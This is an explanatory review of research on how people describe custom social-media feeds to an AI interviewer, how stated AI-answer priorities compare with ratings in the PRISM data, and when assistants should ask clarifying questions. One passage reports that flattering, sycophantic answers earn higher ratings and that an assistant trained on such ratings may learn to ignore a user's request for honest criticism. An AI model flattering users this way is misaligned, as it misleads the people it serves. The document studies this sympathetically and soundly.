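Bluesky, a social network for short posts, lets outside developers build feeds, and its users can already choose from tens of thousands. Popowski and colleagues ask why custom feeds are not even more common, given how many people complain about feeds that maximise engagement. They attribute this to an articulation gap, meaning that people want a custom feed but do not foresee the choices it involves when they try to describe one. For example, someone who asks for funny posts also has to decide how much sarcasm they want, and someone who asks for new research has to decide how far outside their own field it can be. If they overlook these choices, the feed may contain so many unwanted posts that they stop using it.

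People tend to believe they understand something well until they have to explain it step by step (the illusion of explanatory depth). They also tend to plan as if everything will go well (the planning fallacy). These two findings from psychology would predict that a person describing a feed will list attractive topics and forget to rule out the adverts and quarrels that come with them. People can also be mistaken about what they value, but the articulation gap would affect even someone who wasn't.

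Librarians have long dealt with a similar problem through the reference interview. A librarian treats a reader's first request as provisional and asks questions until both of them understand what the reader needs.

### Three rounds of questions

The interviewer in this study is a program that uses GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. It starts from the description a person has written, asks one question at a time, and aims for two or three questions in each of three stages. In one set of examples, the person wants a food feed with recipes, opinions on popular dishes, healthy cooking, restaurants and local deals.

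- **Purpose.** The interviewer finds out what the posts should do for the reader and how the reader wants to feel. For the food feed, it asks whether the reader mainly wants things to act on soon, entertainment, or a mix.
- **Topics.** It looks for neighbouring subjects to include and unwanted ones to leave out. Here it asks about kitchen gadgets, cooking failures, restaurant gossip and the history of food, among others.
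- **Attributes of posts.** It asks about tone, depth and anything that would annoy or upset the reader. In this case it asks how sharp the snark may be, from playful teasing to harsh jokes.

After each answer, the user marks the preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. At the end of the interview, the program writes a detailed description of the feed, which the user can correct. GPT-5 then discards irrelevant posts and scores the rest against the description, without using likes or replies.

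A small question can change a feed. One participant had asked for informative posts about current events and what was happening in "my community". The interviewer asked which city or region that meant, and the participant, who had not thought to specify it, answered northeast Ohio and marked this as preferred. The new description specified calm local updates on topics such as the weather, road work and new businesses, with national news only when it clearly affected the area. The participant preferred the resulting feed for its local focus and complained that the first one had contained irrelevant weather alerts.

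### Two feeds for each of 400 people

Popowski and colleagues recruited 400 American users of X through two websites for paid online tasks. Each participant chose a kind of feed and described it without help. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to either the interview or a second attempt with written guidance. The guidance covered the same topics as the interviewer's questions, including the feed's purpose, its subjects, how participants wanted to feel, and what to favour or avoid.

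The program built one feed from each description, using a fixed collection of up to 20,000 Bluesky posts. While it did so, participants answered questions about workload on scales from 0 to 20. They then saw their two feeds side by side in random order, rated the top twenty posts in each, and said which feed they preferred.

| | Interview | Written guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the second feed | 48% | 33% |
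| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the feed from their first description | 29% | 28% |
| Time pressure (0–20) | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Frustration (0–20) | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Sense of success (0–20) | 17.1 | 15.1 |

If interviewed people had no real preference between their feeds, a lead this large for the interview feed would arise by chance only about four times in a thousand. The guidance group showed no significant preference. About the same share of each group preferred the feed from their first description, but a larger share of the interviewed group preferred the new feed and a smaller share was indifferent.

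Ratings of individual posts changed less. Interviewed participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed, up from 50% in their first feed, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. In a feed of twenty posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. The guidance group's ratings did not detectably improve.

The two groups reported about the same mental demand and effort. With roughly 200 people in each, the study was probably large enough to detect even a fairly small difference, unlike the study of 19 Letterboxd users. The guidance group felt slightly more rushed and frustrated, and one member was afraid of "getting it wrong somehow". The interview took longer, and a minority complained about the wait between questions. But everyone was paid to finish, so we can't tell from these figures how many people would complete such an interview unpaid.

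People in the guidance group could have written anything the interviewed people said, and they had a list of things to think about. Many still changed their descriptions so little that they could hardly tell the two feeds apart. A text box with good advice beside it was therefore not enough. Answering "Which region?" is much easier than noticing that you have not named one.

Part of the gain may have arisen simply because a language model ranks posts better when it has a longer and more orderly text to work from. The interviewer's program turned each conversation into a long specification, with examples of posts that deserved high, middling and low scores, while the guidance group's descriptions apparently reached the ranking model much as people had written them. A third group could have settled this, using a program that expanded people's first descriptions into the same format without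 asking them anything.

The quality of the questions also seems to matter. In an earlier study of 102 people, with a cruder interviewer, 40% preferred the interview feed and 38% preferred the original feed, even though people rated the individual posts in the interview feed higher. That interviewer kept narrowing the subject and did not ask how much each answer mattered. One participant mainly wanted positive posts but got a description focused on fashion, and preferred the original feed because it was more positive. Popowski and colleagues then added the importance ratings and told the interviewer to suggest broader options when people became too specific. These changes may explain the better result in the larger study, although the earlier groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

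Even the improved interviewer could make feeds worse by asking for too much detail. Some people found their interview feed repetitive. Others, including one who had asked for *Star Wars*, got irrelevant posts because too few posts in the collection met all their conditions. People also answer questions they don't care about, and a program can easily treat those answers as firm preferences.

The largest gap in the evidence is that participants judged their feeds minutes after describing them, so the study measured immediate satisfaction, not whether they kept using the feed or later regretted the time they spent on it. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have recognised the feed they had worked harder on and favoured it for that reason. The study suggests that good questions can improve a description, but because both feeds came from written descriptions, it did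 not test whether the improved feed was better than one ranked by clicks.

### Revising a description after seeing the feed

Participants in the interview study could correct the final description, but they couldn't revise it after seeing the posts. Two other Bluesky tools let users do that, and small studies of these tools suggest that people often learn what is wrong with a description only by reading the feed it produces.

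*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 people, nearly all academics, a tool that turns a written description into a feed with editable sources and rules. Over a median of 11 days, participants built 36 feeds and manually regenerated them 103 times. Four people kept refining their feeds and thought the effort worthwhile. Five made few changes because their first feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one. One of these six noticed that the posts they engaged with most came from accounts they already followed, and went back to their ordinary feed.

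Some participants could recognise what they wanted but could not describe it. One struggled to define posts in which somebody recommends a tool without quite advertising it. Another suggested talking to the system while looking at the feed, so that the conversation and the feed could inform each other.

*Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) put the controls inside the feed and tested them in studies of seven and ten people. In the larger study, six people noticed a problem by reading the posts, and each time the feed had changed in the way they wanted, but too much. One person marked a few food posts as preferred and got a feed full of food. Another excluded a dietary term, which emptied the feed, and then restored it by telling the program to match the rule's meaning instead of the exact word.

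People typically set a general direction first and then made small corrections as they read. But quick corrections can leave behind what Goyal and colleagues call preference debt, old rules that no longer match what users want and that they eventually have to clean up. One participant expected to spoil the feed with quick reactions and then repair it every couple of days.

These experiences suggest that an interviewer should save some questions until the user has seen the resulting feed. "Would you like posts about food?" is hard to answer well because the person has to imagine how many there will be. "Fourteen of these twenty posts are about food. Is that too many?" is much easier. It also asks about the balance of the whole feed, which people couldn't specify in Pilot or the interview system because both evaluated posts one at a time. Six of the ten Pilot users wanted more variety or balance,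 and one wanted about a tenth of the feed to be chosen without regard to their preferences.

### Does the interview create the preference it reports?

The participant from northeast Ohio clearly had an answer before the interviewer asked, but someone who wants a food feed may not have a settled view on snark. Participants in the interview study often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. They may have done this to save typing, but the interviewer may also have created the preferences it recorded.

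Psychologists had raised this possibility long before language models. According to the theory of constructed preference, which grew out of experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in the early 1970s, people often have no ready-made preference to report. They work one out when asked, and the form of the question affects the result. In a typical experiment, people consider two bets, such as a near-certain chance of winning $4 and a one-in-three chance of winning $16. Many choose the safer bet, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people name a higher price for the riskier one. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws it to the size of the prize.

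If two reasonable questions give opposite answers, the person may have had no settled preference between the bets before being asked. The theory still allows for settled preferences, such as those of someone who has eaten the same breakfast for twenty years. Construction matters most when a choice is unfamiliar or involves awkward trade-offs, and both are often true when someone describes a feed for the first time.

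The interview study's ratings show a sign of preference construction. Everyone wrote their first description before being randomly assigned to a group, so the first feeds should have been about equally good in both groups, but the interviewed group rated theirs lower. The researchers estimate that the odds of a higher rating for a post in a first feed were 1.36 times as high in the guidance group. Within the interviewed group, the odds of a higher rating were 1.28 times as high for posts in the interview feed as for posts in the first feed, which does not quite make up the difference. The interviewed group was therefore about as pleased with the posts in its improved feed as the guidance group was with the posts in its first feed.

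Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting by getting them to think more deeply about what they wanted. If so, they may have judged their first feed more accurately than the guidance group did. But by asking about things like snark, the interview may also have taught people to notice and mind things that had never bothered them. Popowski and colleagues accept that suggestions help people form preferences as well as express them, and recommend that systems present suggestions as provisional and let people revise their answers.

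*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that agents should help users form preferences. Someone buying their first hiking boots may never have thought about treads, and can't say how deep the treads should be until the agent explains how depth affects where the buyer can walk safely. The paper uses a distinction from economics to divide a product's features into three groups. People can state a preference about search features, such as price, as soon as they are asked. They need to see examples before they can judge experience features, and an explanation before they can judge credence features. The same feature can fall into different groups for different people.

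To test this, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and to state preferences about ten features. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples, and in 75% after getting an explanation. However, the researchers counted any written preference as a success, even if it only repeated an example.

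They also built a benchmark with simulated shoppers, each looking for one particular item. An agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns and then recommends five items, and the shopper picks one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 led shoppers to the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all their preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help them develop those preferences. None of the five models tested explained technical features unprompted. Newer models may do better.

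But this benchmark can't measure whether an agent has implanted a want. Each simulated shopper has a hidden target item, *x*, and prefers whatever value *x* has for every feature. The agent can lead the shopper to form opinions about more features, but it can't change *x*, whereas a conversation might change which boots a real shopper wants. Every preference that a simulated shopper forms is therefore correct by definition. The model describes people discovering preferences that were already fixed, although Saracay and colleagues call this constructing preferences.

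### Telling a discovered want from an implanted one

A want is implanted when it comes only from a suggestion, so that a different suggestion would have produced a different want just as easily. Not every new want is like this. For example, a hiker who learns that some boots run narrow may decide to look for a wide pair. That preference is new, but it follows from a fact about boots and an old wish to avoid blisters.

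One way to check whether the interview draws out people's tastes or changes them is to collect their judgements beforehand. In the earlier study of 102 people, participants chose between pairs of posts after describing their feeds. The interview feeds' rankings agreed with 61% of these choices, compared with 48% for the feeds from people's first descriptions. If participants had chosen before the interview, a figure still near 61% would mean the interviewer had drawn out tastes they already had, while a drop to about 48% would mean the interview had probably changed how they judged posts. This test works better for tastes than for technical matters, because a hiker who has learned about boots ought to choose differently afterwards.

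Researchers could also vary the suggestions at random. An interviewer might offer half the participants a choice between a neutral tone and light humour, and the other half a choice between light humour and sharp satire, with everyone free to give another answer. If many people in the first group chose a neutral tone and hardly anybody in the second asked for it, the options offered would have determined many of the answers. If both groups gave similar descriptions, their preferences probably existed before the interview.

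Researchers could return two weeks later, ask people to describe their feed again without help, and have them rate unlabelled posts from both feeds. This would filter out answers that people gave only to get through the interview. But how long a want lasts is weak evidence of whether it is genuine, since advertising can implant wants that last for years and a genuine interest in an election may end on polling day.

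A better follow-up would show people which parts of the description came from the interviewer and what else it might have suggested, then ask whether they wanted to change anything. This would test whether people still endorse the description after reflecting on it. An interviewer with something to sell could bias the test, so somebody else should choose the alternatives.

Some wants will pass only part of these tests. One interviewer might lead a person to a feed about astronomy, another might lead the same person to one about geology, and the person might enjoy either for years. Neither interviewer would have discovered a specific want that already existed, but the person wouldn't necessarily be worse off. For wants like these, researchers would learn more by checking how people fare with the feeds than by trying to establish which one they wanted first.

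## What people say they value in AI answers and what they rate highly

Many assistants have a settings page where users can describe the answers they want, often in broad terms such as "accurate" or "creative". Such a description is useful only if it helps predict how the user will judge real answers. Chen and Zheng tested this on PRISM, a public dataset that links a survey of what people want from AI to the same people's ratings of particular answers. People's broad priorities predicted little about which answers they would rate highly, though their specific requests predicted more.

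### Seven priorities and 29,347 ratings

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) uses data collected in November and December 2023. Participants filled in a survey and then talked to language models, so that researchers could see how far their preferences in conversation differed from those in the survey. In the survey, they rated from 0 to 100 how important it was that an AI give factual and informative answers, and did the same for helpfulness, good writing, safety, a range of viewpoints, creativity and fit with their own values. Each person then held up to seven conversations. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer from "terrible" to "perfect". Chen and Zheng analysed 29,347 of these ratings, given by 1,396 people to answers from 21 models.

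Participants rated nearly every attribute as important. Helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89 and good writing 87, and only fit with one's own values was much lower, at 54. Chen and Zheng therefore worked mainly with relative priorities, meaning how far a person rated each attribute above or below their own average. They also compared ratings only among answers to the same message, so that harsh raters and difficult requests would not distort the results.

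They then measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were stand-ins for the surveyed attributes. For factuality they counted numbers and capitalised words, for safety they counted cautionary phrases, and for helpfulness they measured how close the answer was in meaning to the request. The survey had not covered the other five, which were length, lists and headings, positive tone, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or disclaimers. In simplified form, their model is

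$$\text{rating} = \alpha + \sum_k (\beta_k + \gamma_k S_k)\,x_k + \text{model} + \text{position} + \text{noise}$$

Here α is the general level of ratings in the conversation, *x* is how much of feature *k* the answer has, and *S* is the priority the person gives to the matching attribute. The average reward for the feature is β, and the extra reward from people who say the attribute matters more to them is γ. A positive γ means that people's ratings match what they say they value. The last terms adjust for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

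| Feature of the answer | In the survey? | Rating points for a one-standard-deviation increase |
|---|---|---|
| Length | no | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the request | yes, as helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | no | 1.93 |
| Coherence | yes, as good writing | 1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | yes, as safety | 0.05 |
| Refusals or disclaimers | no | −2.14 |

The model's identity and the answer's position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings of answers to the same message. Adding the seven stand-ins raised this to 22.6%, and adding the five unsurveyed features instead raised it to 23.1%. Answer length wasn't randomized, so longer answers may have earned higher ratings because they contained more useful material. The PRISM researchers also told the models to stay under 50 words, so a preference for longer answers in this data may only mean that people wanted an extra sentence.

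People's stated priorities barely changed these rewards. The average γ was 0.09 rating points, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the stand-ins for what people value were poor, so this result doesn't show that people don't know what they value. For example, readers hardly perceived answers with more numbers and names as more factual, so someone who cares about facts had little reason to rate those answers higher. Readers did perceive longer answers as more factual.

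Chen and Zheng therefore tried two other measures of each attribute. One combined all twelve features, weighted by how well they predicted readers' perceptions of the attribute. The other ignored the text and used other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the answer. When they analysed all three measures together, the average γ was 0.00 for the stand-ins, 0.33 for the combined features and 0.85 for other people's perceptions. For example, people who gave safety a high priority tended to give higher ratings to models that others perceived as safe. Only the difference between 0.00 and 0.85 was statistically clear.

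A good overall impression can also affect each of other people's specific judgements. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed people one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who acted warm in one and cold in the other. Those who saw the warm interview found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating. A good answer may likewise seem safer, more factual and more creative. In PRISM, models that scored well on one attribute tended to score well on the rest (an average correlation of 0.92).

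To check for this, Chen and Zheng paired each priority with perceptions of the wrong attribute. The match disappeared, with an average γ of −0.06 compared with 0.93 for the right pairs. So people's priorities do correspond to something specific in the answers they like. But for a typical difference in priorities and perceptions, the effect is less than one point on a 100-point scale, while the best and worst answers to the same message typically differed by 52 points.

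### Requests for shorter answers

After each conversation, participants could comment in their own words. Chen and Zheng used keyword rules to find requests about length in these comments. At least once, 7% of participants asked for shorter answers and 24% asked for longer ones. The true shares are probably higher, since the rules missed roughly four in five requests, especially indirect ones.

People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations rewarded length less. Chen and Zheng estimate that someone who asked in all their other conversations would reward length by about 6 points less than someone who never did, enough to cancel the average reward of 5.56 points. Few people ask that consistently, and the estimated drop was 3.5 points when the analysis used only earlier conversations. People's relative priorities in the survey, however, added no detectable information about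 how much they rewarded length.

Oddly, people's requests about length did not match their ratings in the conversation that prompted the requests. Perhaps people ask for shorter answers when all four are too long and differ little in length, so length has little effect on the ratings.

These results suggest that assistants should ask about things a user can see in an answer. Asking how important helpfulness is would tell an assistant almost nothing, because nearly everyone will say "very". Asking "Would half this length have been enough?" will get different replies from different people, and the assistant can act on them. A good question would also specify the kind of request, since someone who wants one line about a train time may want a full page about a tax dispute. Participants favoured longer answers more strongly when they had written a long message or raised a controversial topic.

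PRISM can't confirm this advice because nobody asked participants beforehand how long they liked answers to be. Their requests were more concrete than their survey responses, but they also came after participants had read some answers, and only from those who cared enough to comment. Either the timing or the self-selection could explain why the requests were more informative. Chen and Zheng propose asking people abstract and concrete questions about the same qualities before they see any answers, which would separate the effect of wording from the effect of experience.

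### How much does personal information improve predictions?

Even the specific requests did little to help predict which of two new answers a person would rate higher. A statistical model that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding a person's comments from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra pair in 770, and no other personal information helped more. Using a more flexible model without personal information raised it by 1.11 points, or about one pair in 90. Adding stated priorities did not detectably improve predictions, and adding demographic details made them worse.

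This could mean that people want much the same things, or that the researchers had too little data on each person. Chen and Zheng's estimates suggest that people differ. The standard deviation of individual rewards for length was about three-quarters of the average reward. If those rewards follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven would prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. But a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to identify those people. Estimates from one half of a person's conversations hardly matched estimates from the other half (a correlation of 0.02), and simulations with real differences of this size produced similarly poor agreement. An assistant with a year of someone's comments might gain much more than 0.13 points.

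Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalised models on the people they were meant for. In September 2025 they brought back 530 PRISM participants, who compared four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic version of Llama, Meta's openly available language model;
- the same model with extra training on all participants' PRISM ratings;
- a version with similar training that also learned a short code for each participant from that person's own ratings;
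- a Llama model that received a written profile of the participant, based either on demographics alone or also on their statements, conversations and ratings.

Participants talked to all four in each of four rounds. One round was about emotional wellbeing, which the original PRISM study had not set as a topic.

| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) |
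|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | — |
| Written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on individual ratings therefore added only about 1.5 points over training on pooled ratings. The written profile did worse than no personal information, but this was largely another effect of length. Models with a profile wrote shorter opening answers, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the two with extra training. Much of their disadvantage disappeared when Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. The models were also small and the researchers had not optimised the profile prompts, so profiles may work better in leading assistants.

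On average, participants gave methods that use ratings or stated preferences an acceptability score of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history.

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for fiction and poetry. Sixty readers completed a survey about their reading habits, favourite genres and the qualities they valued, such as original style. Each reader then chose between two excerpts of about 150 words, 100 times. A program trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the rest with 75.8% accuracy. Programs that used the survey answers, with or without examples of the reader's choices, were about 50% to 63% accurate. The paper concludes that stated preferences were of limited use.

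The 75.8% figure is probably too high. In each test, the researchers trained the program in ten stages, checked it after each stage on the same ten held-out pairs, and reported the best result. With so few pairs, some stage will often do well by luck. If ten independent programs guessed at random, the best would average about 74%. The real inflation is smaller because successive stages of one program resemble each other. However, methods without this selection show little advantage for choices over words. A language model was right 61.4% of the time both when it read only the survey answers and demographic details and when it worked from a profile summarising 90 of the reader's choices. The study gives stronger evidence that literary taste is hard to predict than that behaviour predicts it better than words do.

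The survey may also have been too abstract for the task. A reader who values rich characters will have trouble finding them in 150 words. Chung and colleagues accept that their questions may have missed what mattered to readers when they chose. Some answers did match readers' choices. In one group of nine readers whose choices leaned towards suspense, all had said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thrillers.

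### Why people may give the wrong reasons

People may also misjudge why they like something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. They argued that people explain themselves with plausible theories about what would have influenced them, so their explanations are accurate when those theories happen to be right.

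In their best-known example, researchers asked passers-by in a shopping mall to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare report that nobody gave position as a reason, and that virtually everyone denied it had any effect when asked directly.

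Length, like position, may sometimes sway readers without their realising it, so that they call an answer informative because it is long. But length is easier to notice than position, and some PRISM participants complained about it unprompted.

Philosophers still dispute what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite it against introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to report. PRISM offers some support for a similar distinction, between how an answer seems to people and what makes it seem that way. When participants explained why they had preferred an answer, their reasons were closely associated with how they had perceived it (a standardised association of 0.55) but barely with its measured features (0.05 or less). "I chose it because it seemed factual" can be true even if the speaker doesn't know what made it seem factual.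 The close association may be partly due to people reporting their reasons and perceptions together, after they had picked the answer.

People will even give reasons for choices they did not make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps they mentioned only afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. Johansson told BPS Research Digest that interviews after the experiment confirmed participants had not just been afraid to speak up.

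Participants explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photo they were holding looked solemn, so not every explanation was invented. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) found the same effect, known as choice blindness, with jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

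Choice blindness is a problem for assistants that ask users to confirm a stored preference. If an assistant wrongly records that someone likes blunt criticism, that person may accept the record and even explain why it is true. Choice blindness also makes a PRISM-X result harder to interpret. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Their preferences may have been that stable, or they may have been ready to endorse any sensible statement presented as their own. Nearly half edited the text, so not everyone accepted it without thought. Researchers could test this by showing some people a stranger's statement in place of their own.

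### Which is mistaken, the statement or the rating?

When people's stated priorities and their ratings disagree, the ratings may be wrong. A rating is a momentary reaction that people do not reliably reproduce. In PRISM-X, participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, but their ratings and rankings agreed on the best model in only 68.8% of trials. Their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, agreed with their explicit judgements only 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice among four models. Because these measures disagree with each other, even an accurate statement of someone's preferences could not match them all.

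People can also give high ratings to things they would reject on reflection. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to score the answers for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. Each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, after adjusting for length and other qualities. If someone asks for honest criticism but rates flattery highly, their request is probably a better guide to what will help them. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings may teach it to ignore the request.

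A rating is more trustworthy when the person could judge what they were rating. Readers can tell whether an answer is too long or has an irritating tone, so their ratings on these points are usually better evidence than a general statement made beforehand. But they often can't tell from reading whether a medical claim is true. If someone says they value accuracy and then prefers a long answer that contains a false claim, the rating is probably mistaken, not the stated value.

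Researchers could tell people which claims were false and let them rate the answers again. If the new ratings fitted people's stated priorities better, the mismatch between those priorities and the original ratings came from missing information. Researchers could also show people how much higher they had rated longer answers. Some might decide that they do like longer answers, in which case their stated preferences would need correcting.

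## What questions cost the user, and when an assistant should ask

People rarely tell a platform what they want without being asked, which Lazar and colleagues counted as a hurdle for their proposal. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the workshop of platform experts that Milli and colleagues cited on retention. Most platforms at the workshop reported that at most a few percent of users use ranking controls other than following accounts.

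An internal Meta document from 2021, which later came up in a court case, reports how many people used a setting that hides like counts. When people had to switch it on, 0.72% did. When it was already on, 35% left it on. About a third of users would therefore keep whichever setting they were given, and neither figure shows how many prefer to hide likes. The other 65% presumably switched it off, so people will make an effort to get back something they care about.

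### Why people leave the controls alone

Using a control takes effort and often changes little. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study of YouTube, examined both problems with data from 22,722 volunteers. Its quantitative part, *Meager and inadequate*, describes a browser extension that gave some volunteers a one-click button for rejecting a video, while YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation.

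Volunteers with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 times for those without it. Individuals varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. Among people who gave feedback at most 50 times, the rates were 50 with the button and 23 without, a statistically significant difference. But this second comparison is less reliable because it excludes people based on how often they gave feedback, which is also what it measures. The button did not detectably reduce how much people watched.

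For four groups of volunteers, the extension sent each rejection to YouTube through a different control. For a fifth group, pressing the button sent nothing, as a baseline. According to Engadget, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. Someone who presses "not interested" and still gets almost nine in ten of the unwanted videos has little reason to press it again. Low use is therefore partly a sensible response to ineffective controls, and it doesn't show that people would ignore a good question.

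Rare feedback can also be valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis in which Facebook used light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, to predict what people would dislike. Adding this prediction to the ranking led to a 3.3% increase in a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time.

The workshop participants disagreed about whether generative AI would get more people to say what they want. Some thought an assistant could help because people's wishes are too varied for a fixed menu. Others doubted that people who won't press a button would write full sentences. An assistant has an advantage over a settings page because its user has already started typing and wants something done, and answering a question can improve the result within seconds. But the user also has to deal with every question the assistant asks.

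Many leading chatbots now ask for details without being told to when a request is vague, according to *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026), which shows ChatGPT doing so. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, counted questions in simulated customer-service sessions, where the customers gave details only when asked. With no limit on questions, agents built on eight language models asked an average of 2.84 per session, but the models differed widely. In telecom support, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and its much newer GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6. These rates are for test agents, and a company can change how often its own product asks by changing the product's instructions.

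### When an answer is worth the trouble

A standard rule in decision theory is to gather information only if you expect the improvement in your decision to outweigh what you give up to get it. The expected improvement is called the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule in *Value of Information* to assistants that have to choose between asking and acting.

The assistant starts with a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to each thing *θ* that the user might want. If it takes action *a* and the user wants *θ*, the result is worth *U*(*θ*, *a*). The best it can expect from acting now is

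$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

After a question *q* and an answer *y*, it would have a new belief *b<sub>y</sub>* and could choose again. The value of the question is the average result over the possible answers, minus the result of acting now:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q,b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

If *c* is what a question costs the user, the assistant should ask only when VoI(*q*) is greater than *c*.

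Suppose a traveller asks for a flight to London, and the assistant estimates a 70% chance that they want the cheapest flight and a 30% chance that they want a direct one. The right flight is worth 10 to the traveller and the wrong one 4. Booking the cheapest flight immediately is worth 8.2 on average, while asking first guarantees 10. The question is worth 1.8, so the assistant should ask if the effort of answering would take away less than that. Asking whether the trip is for business or pleasure is worth nothing if the assistant would book the same flight either way, however uncertain it is about the answer.

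Whether an assistant should ask depends partly on what is at stake, which a common alternative, asking whenever confidence falls below some threshold, doesn't take into account. Dong and colleagues tested their method on a game of guessing an animal, where a correct guess was worth 1, and on choosing a medical diagnosis, where a correct choice was worth 10. If an assistant is 90% sure in both cases and a wrong choice is worth nothing, a question that would settle the matter is worth 0.1 for the animal and 1 for the diagnosis. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.5, the assistant should guess the animal but ask about the diagnosis, and no single confidence threshold can produce both decisions.

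To apply the rule, Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate the probabilities, propose a few multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and estimate how those probabilities would change after each possible answer. The assistant asks the question with the highest value after costs, or acts if none is worth asking. Across the animal, medical, flight-choice and online-shopping tasks, the method equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. It needs no tuned threshold, but someone still has to choose *c*, as the researchers did in these experiments.

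The rule can also fail when its estimates are poor. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that neither reduced the burden on users nor made questions more productive. But their version scored a question by how much it was expected to reveal about the user's needs, not by how much it would improve the outcome. Their result therefore counts more against choosing questions by how much they reveal than against the original rule.

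### One answer that settles many guesses

Park and colleagues use a simpler model to show which questions are worth asking. A user has *n* yes-or-no preferences about a piece of work, such as an email or a holiday plan. The assistant asks about *k* of them and guesses the rest, getting *B* wrong. The user's utility is

$$U = n - k - B$$

A question therefore lowers utility as much as a wrong guess does. Suppose there are ten independent preferences, each equally likely to go either way. If the assistant asks nothing, it gets five wrong on average, and utility is 10 − 5 = 5. If it asks one question, it has nine left to guess and gets 4.5 wrong on average, so utility is 10 − 1 − 4.5 = 4.5. Each further question subtracts one point and prevents half a wrong guess on average, so utility falls by another half point. After ten questions, the work is what the user wanted, but utility is zero because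 they had to specify all of it.

Now suppose that the ten preferences fall into two groups of five, and that preferences in the same group always agree. For example, a person who wants a greeting at the top of an email might also want full sentences and a polite closing. The assistant can learn all ten preferences by asking one question about each group, so utility is 10 − 2 − 0 = 8. Each answer replaces five guesses, of which 2.5 would have been wrong on average. A third question would add no information and would lower utility to 7.

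Real preferences are less consistent. Park and colleagues model users as two opposite types, with each preference departing from the user's type with probability *p*. If the types are equally common, asking one question gives an average utility of (*n* − 1)(1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)), while asking nothing gives *n*/2. With ten preferences, asking one question is better than asking nothing as long as *p* is below one-third. At *p* = 0.1, it raises utility from 5 to about 7.4. When *p* is close to one-half, preferences are nearly unrelated and asking is again a waste of effort.

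This also means that the best policy on average can be very bad for people with unusual tastes. Suppose that there are ten preferences, that 19 users in 20 belong to one type, and that every user's preferences match their type exactly. An assistant that always assumes the common type gives 19 users a utility of 10 and the other user 0, an average of 9.5. If it asks everyone one question, they all get 9. An assistant that maximises the average will never ask, because saving 19 people a small effort outweighs getting everything wrong for one person. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, clicks already put people with unusual tastes at a disadvantage, and an assistant that is too reluctant to ask would do the same.

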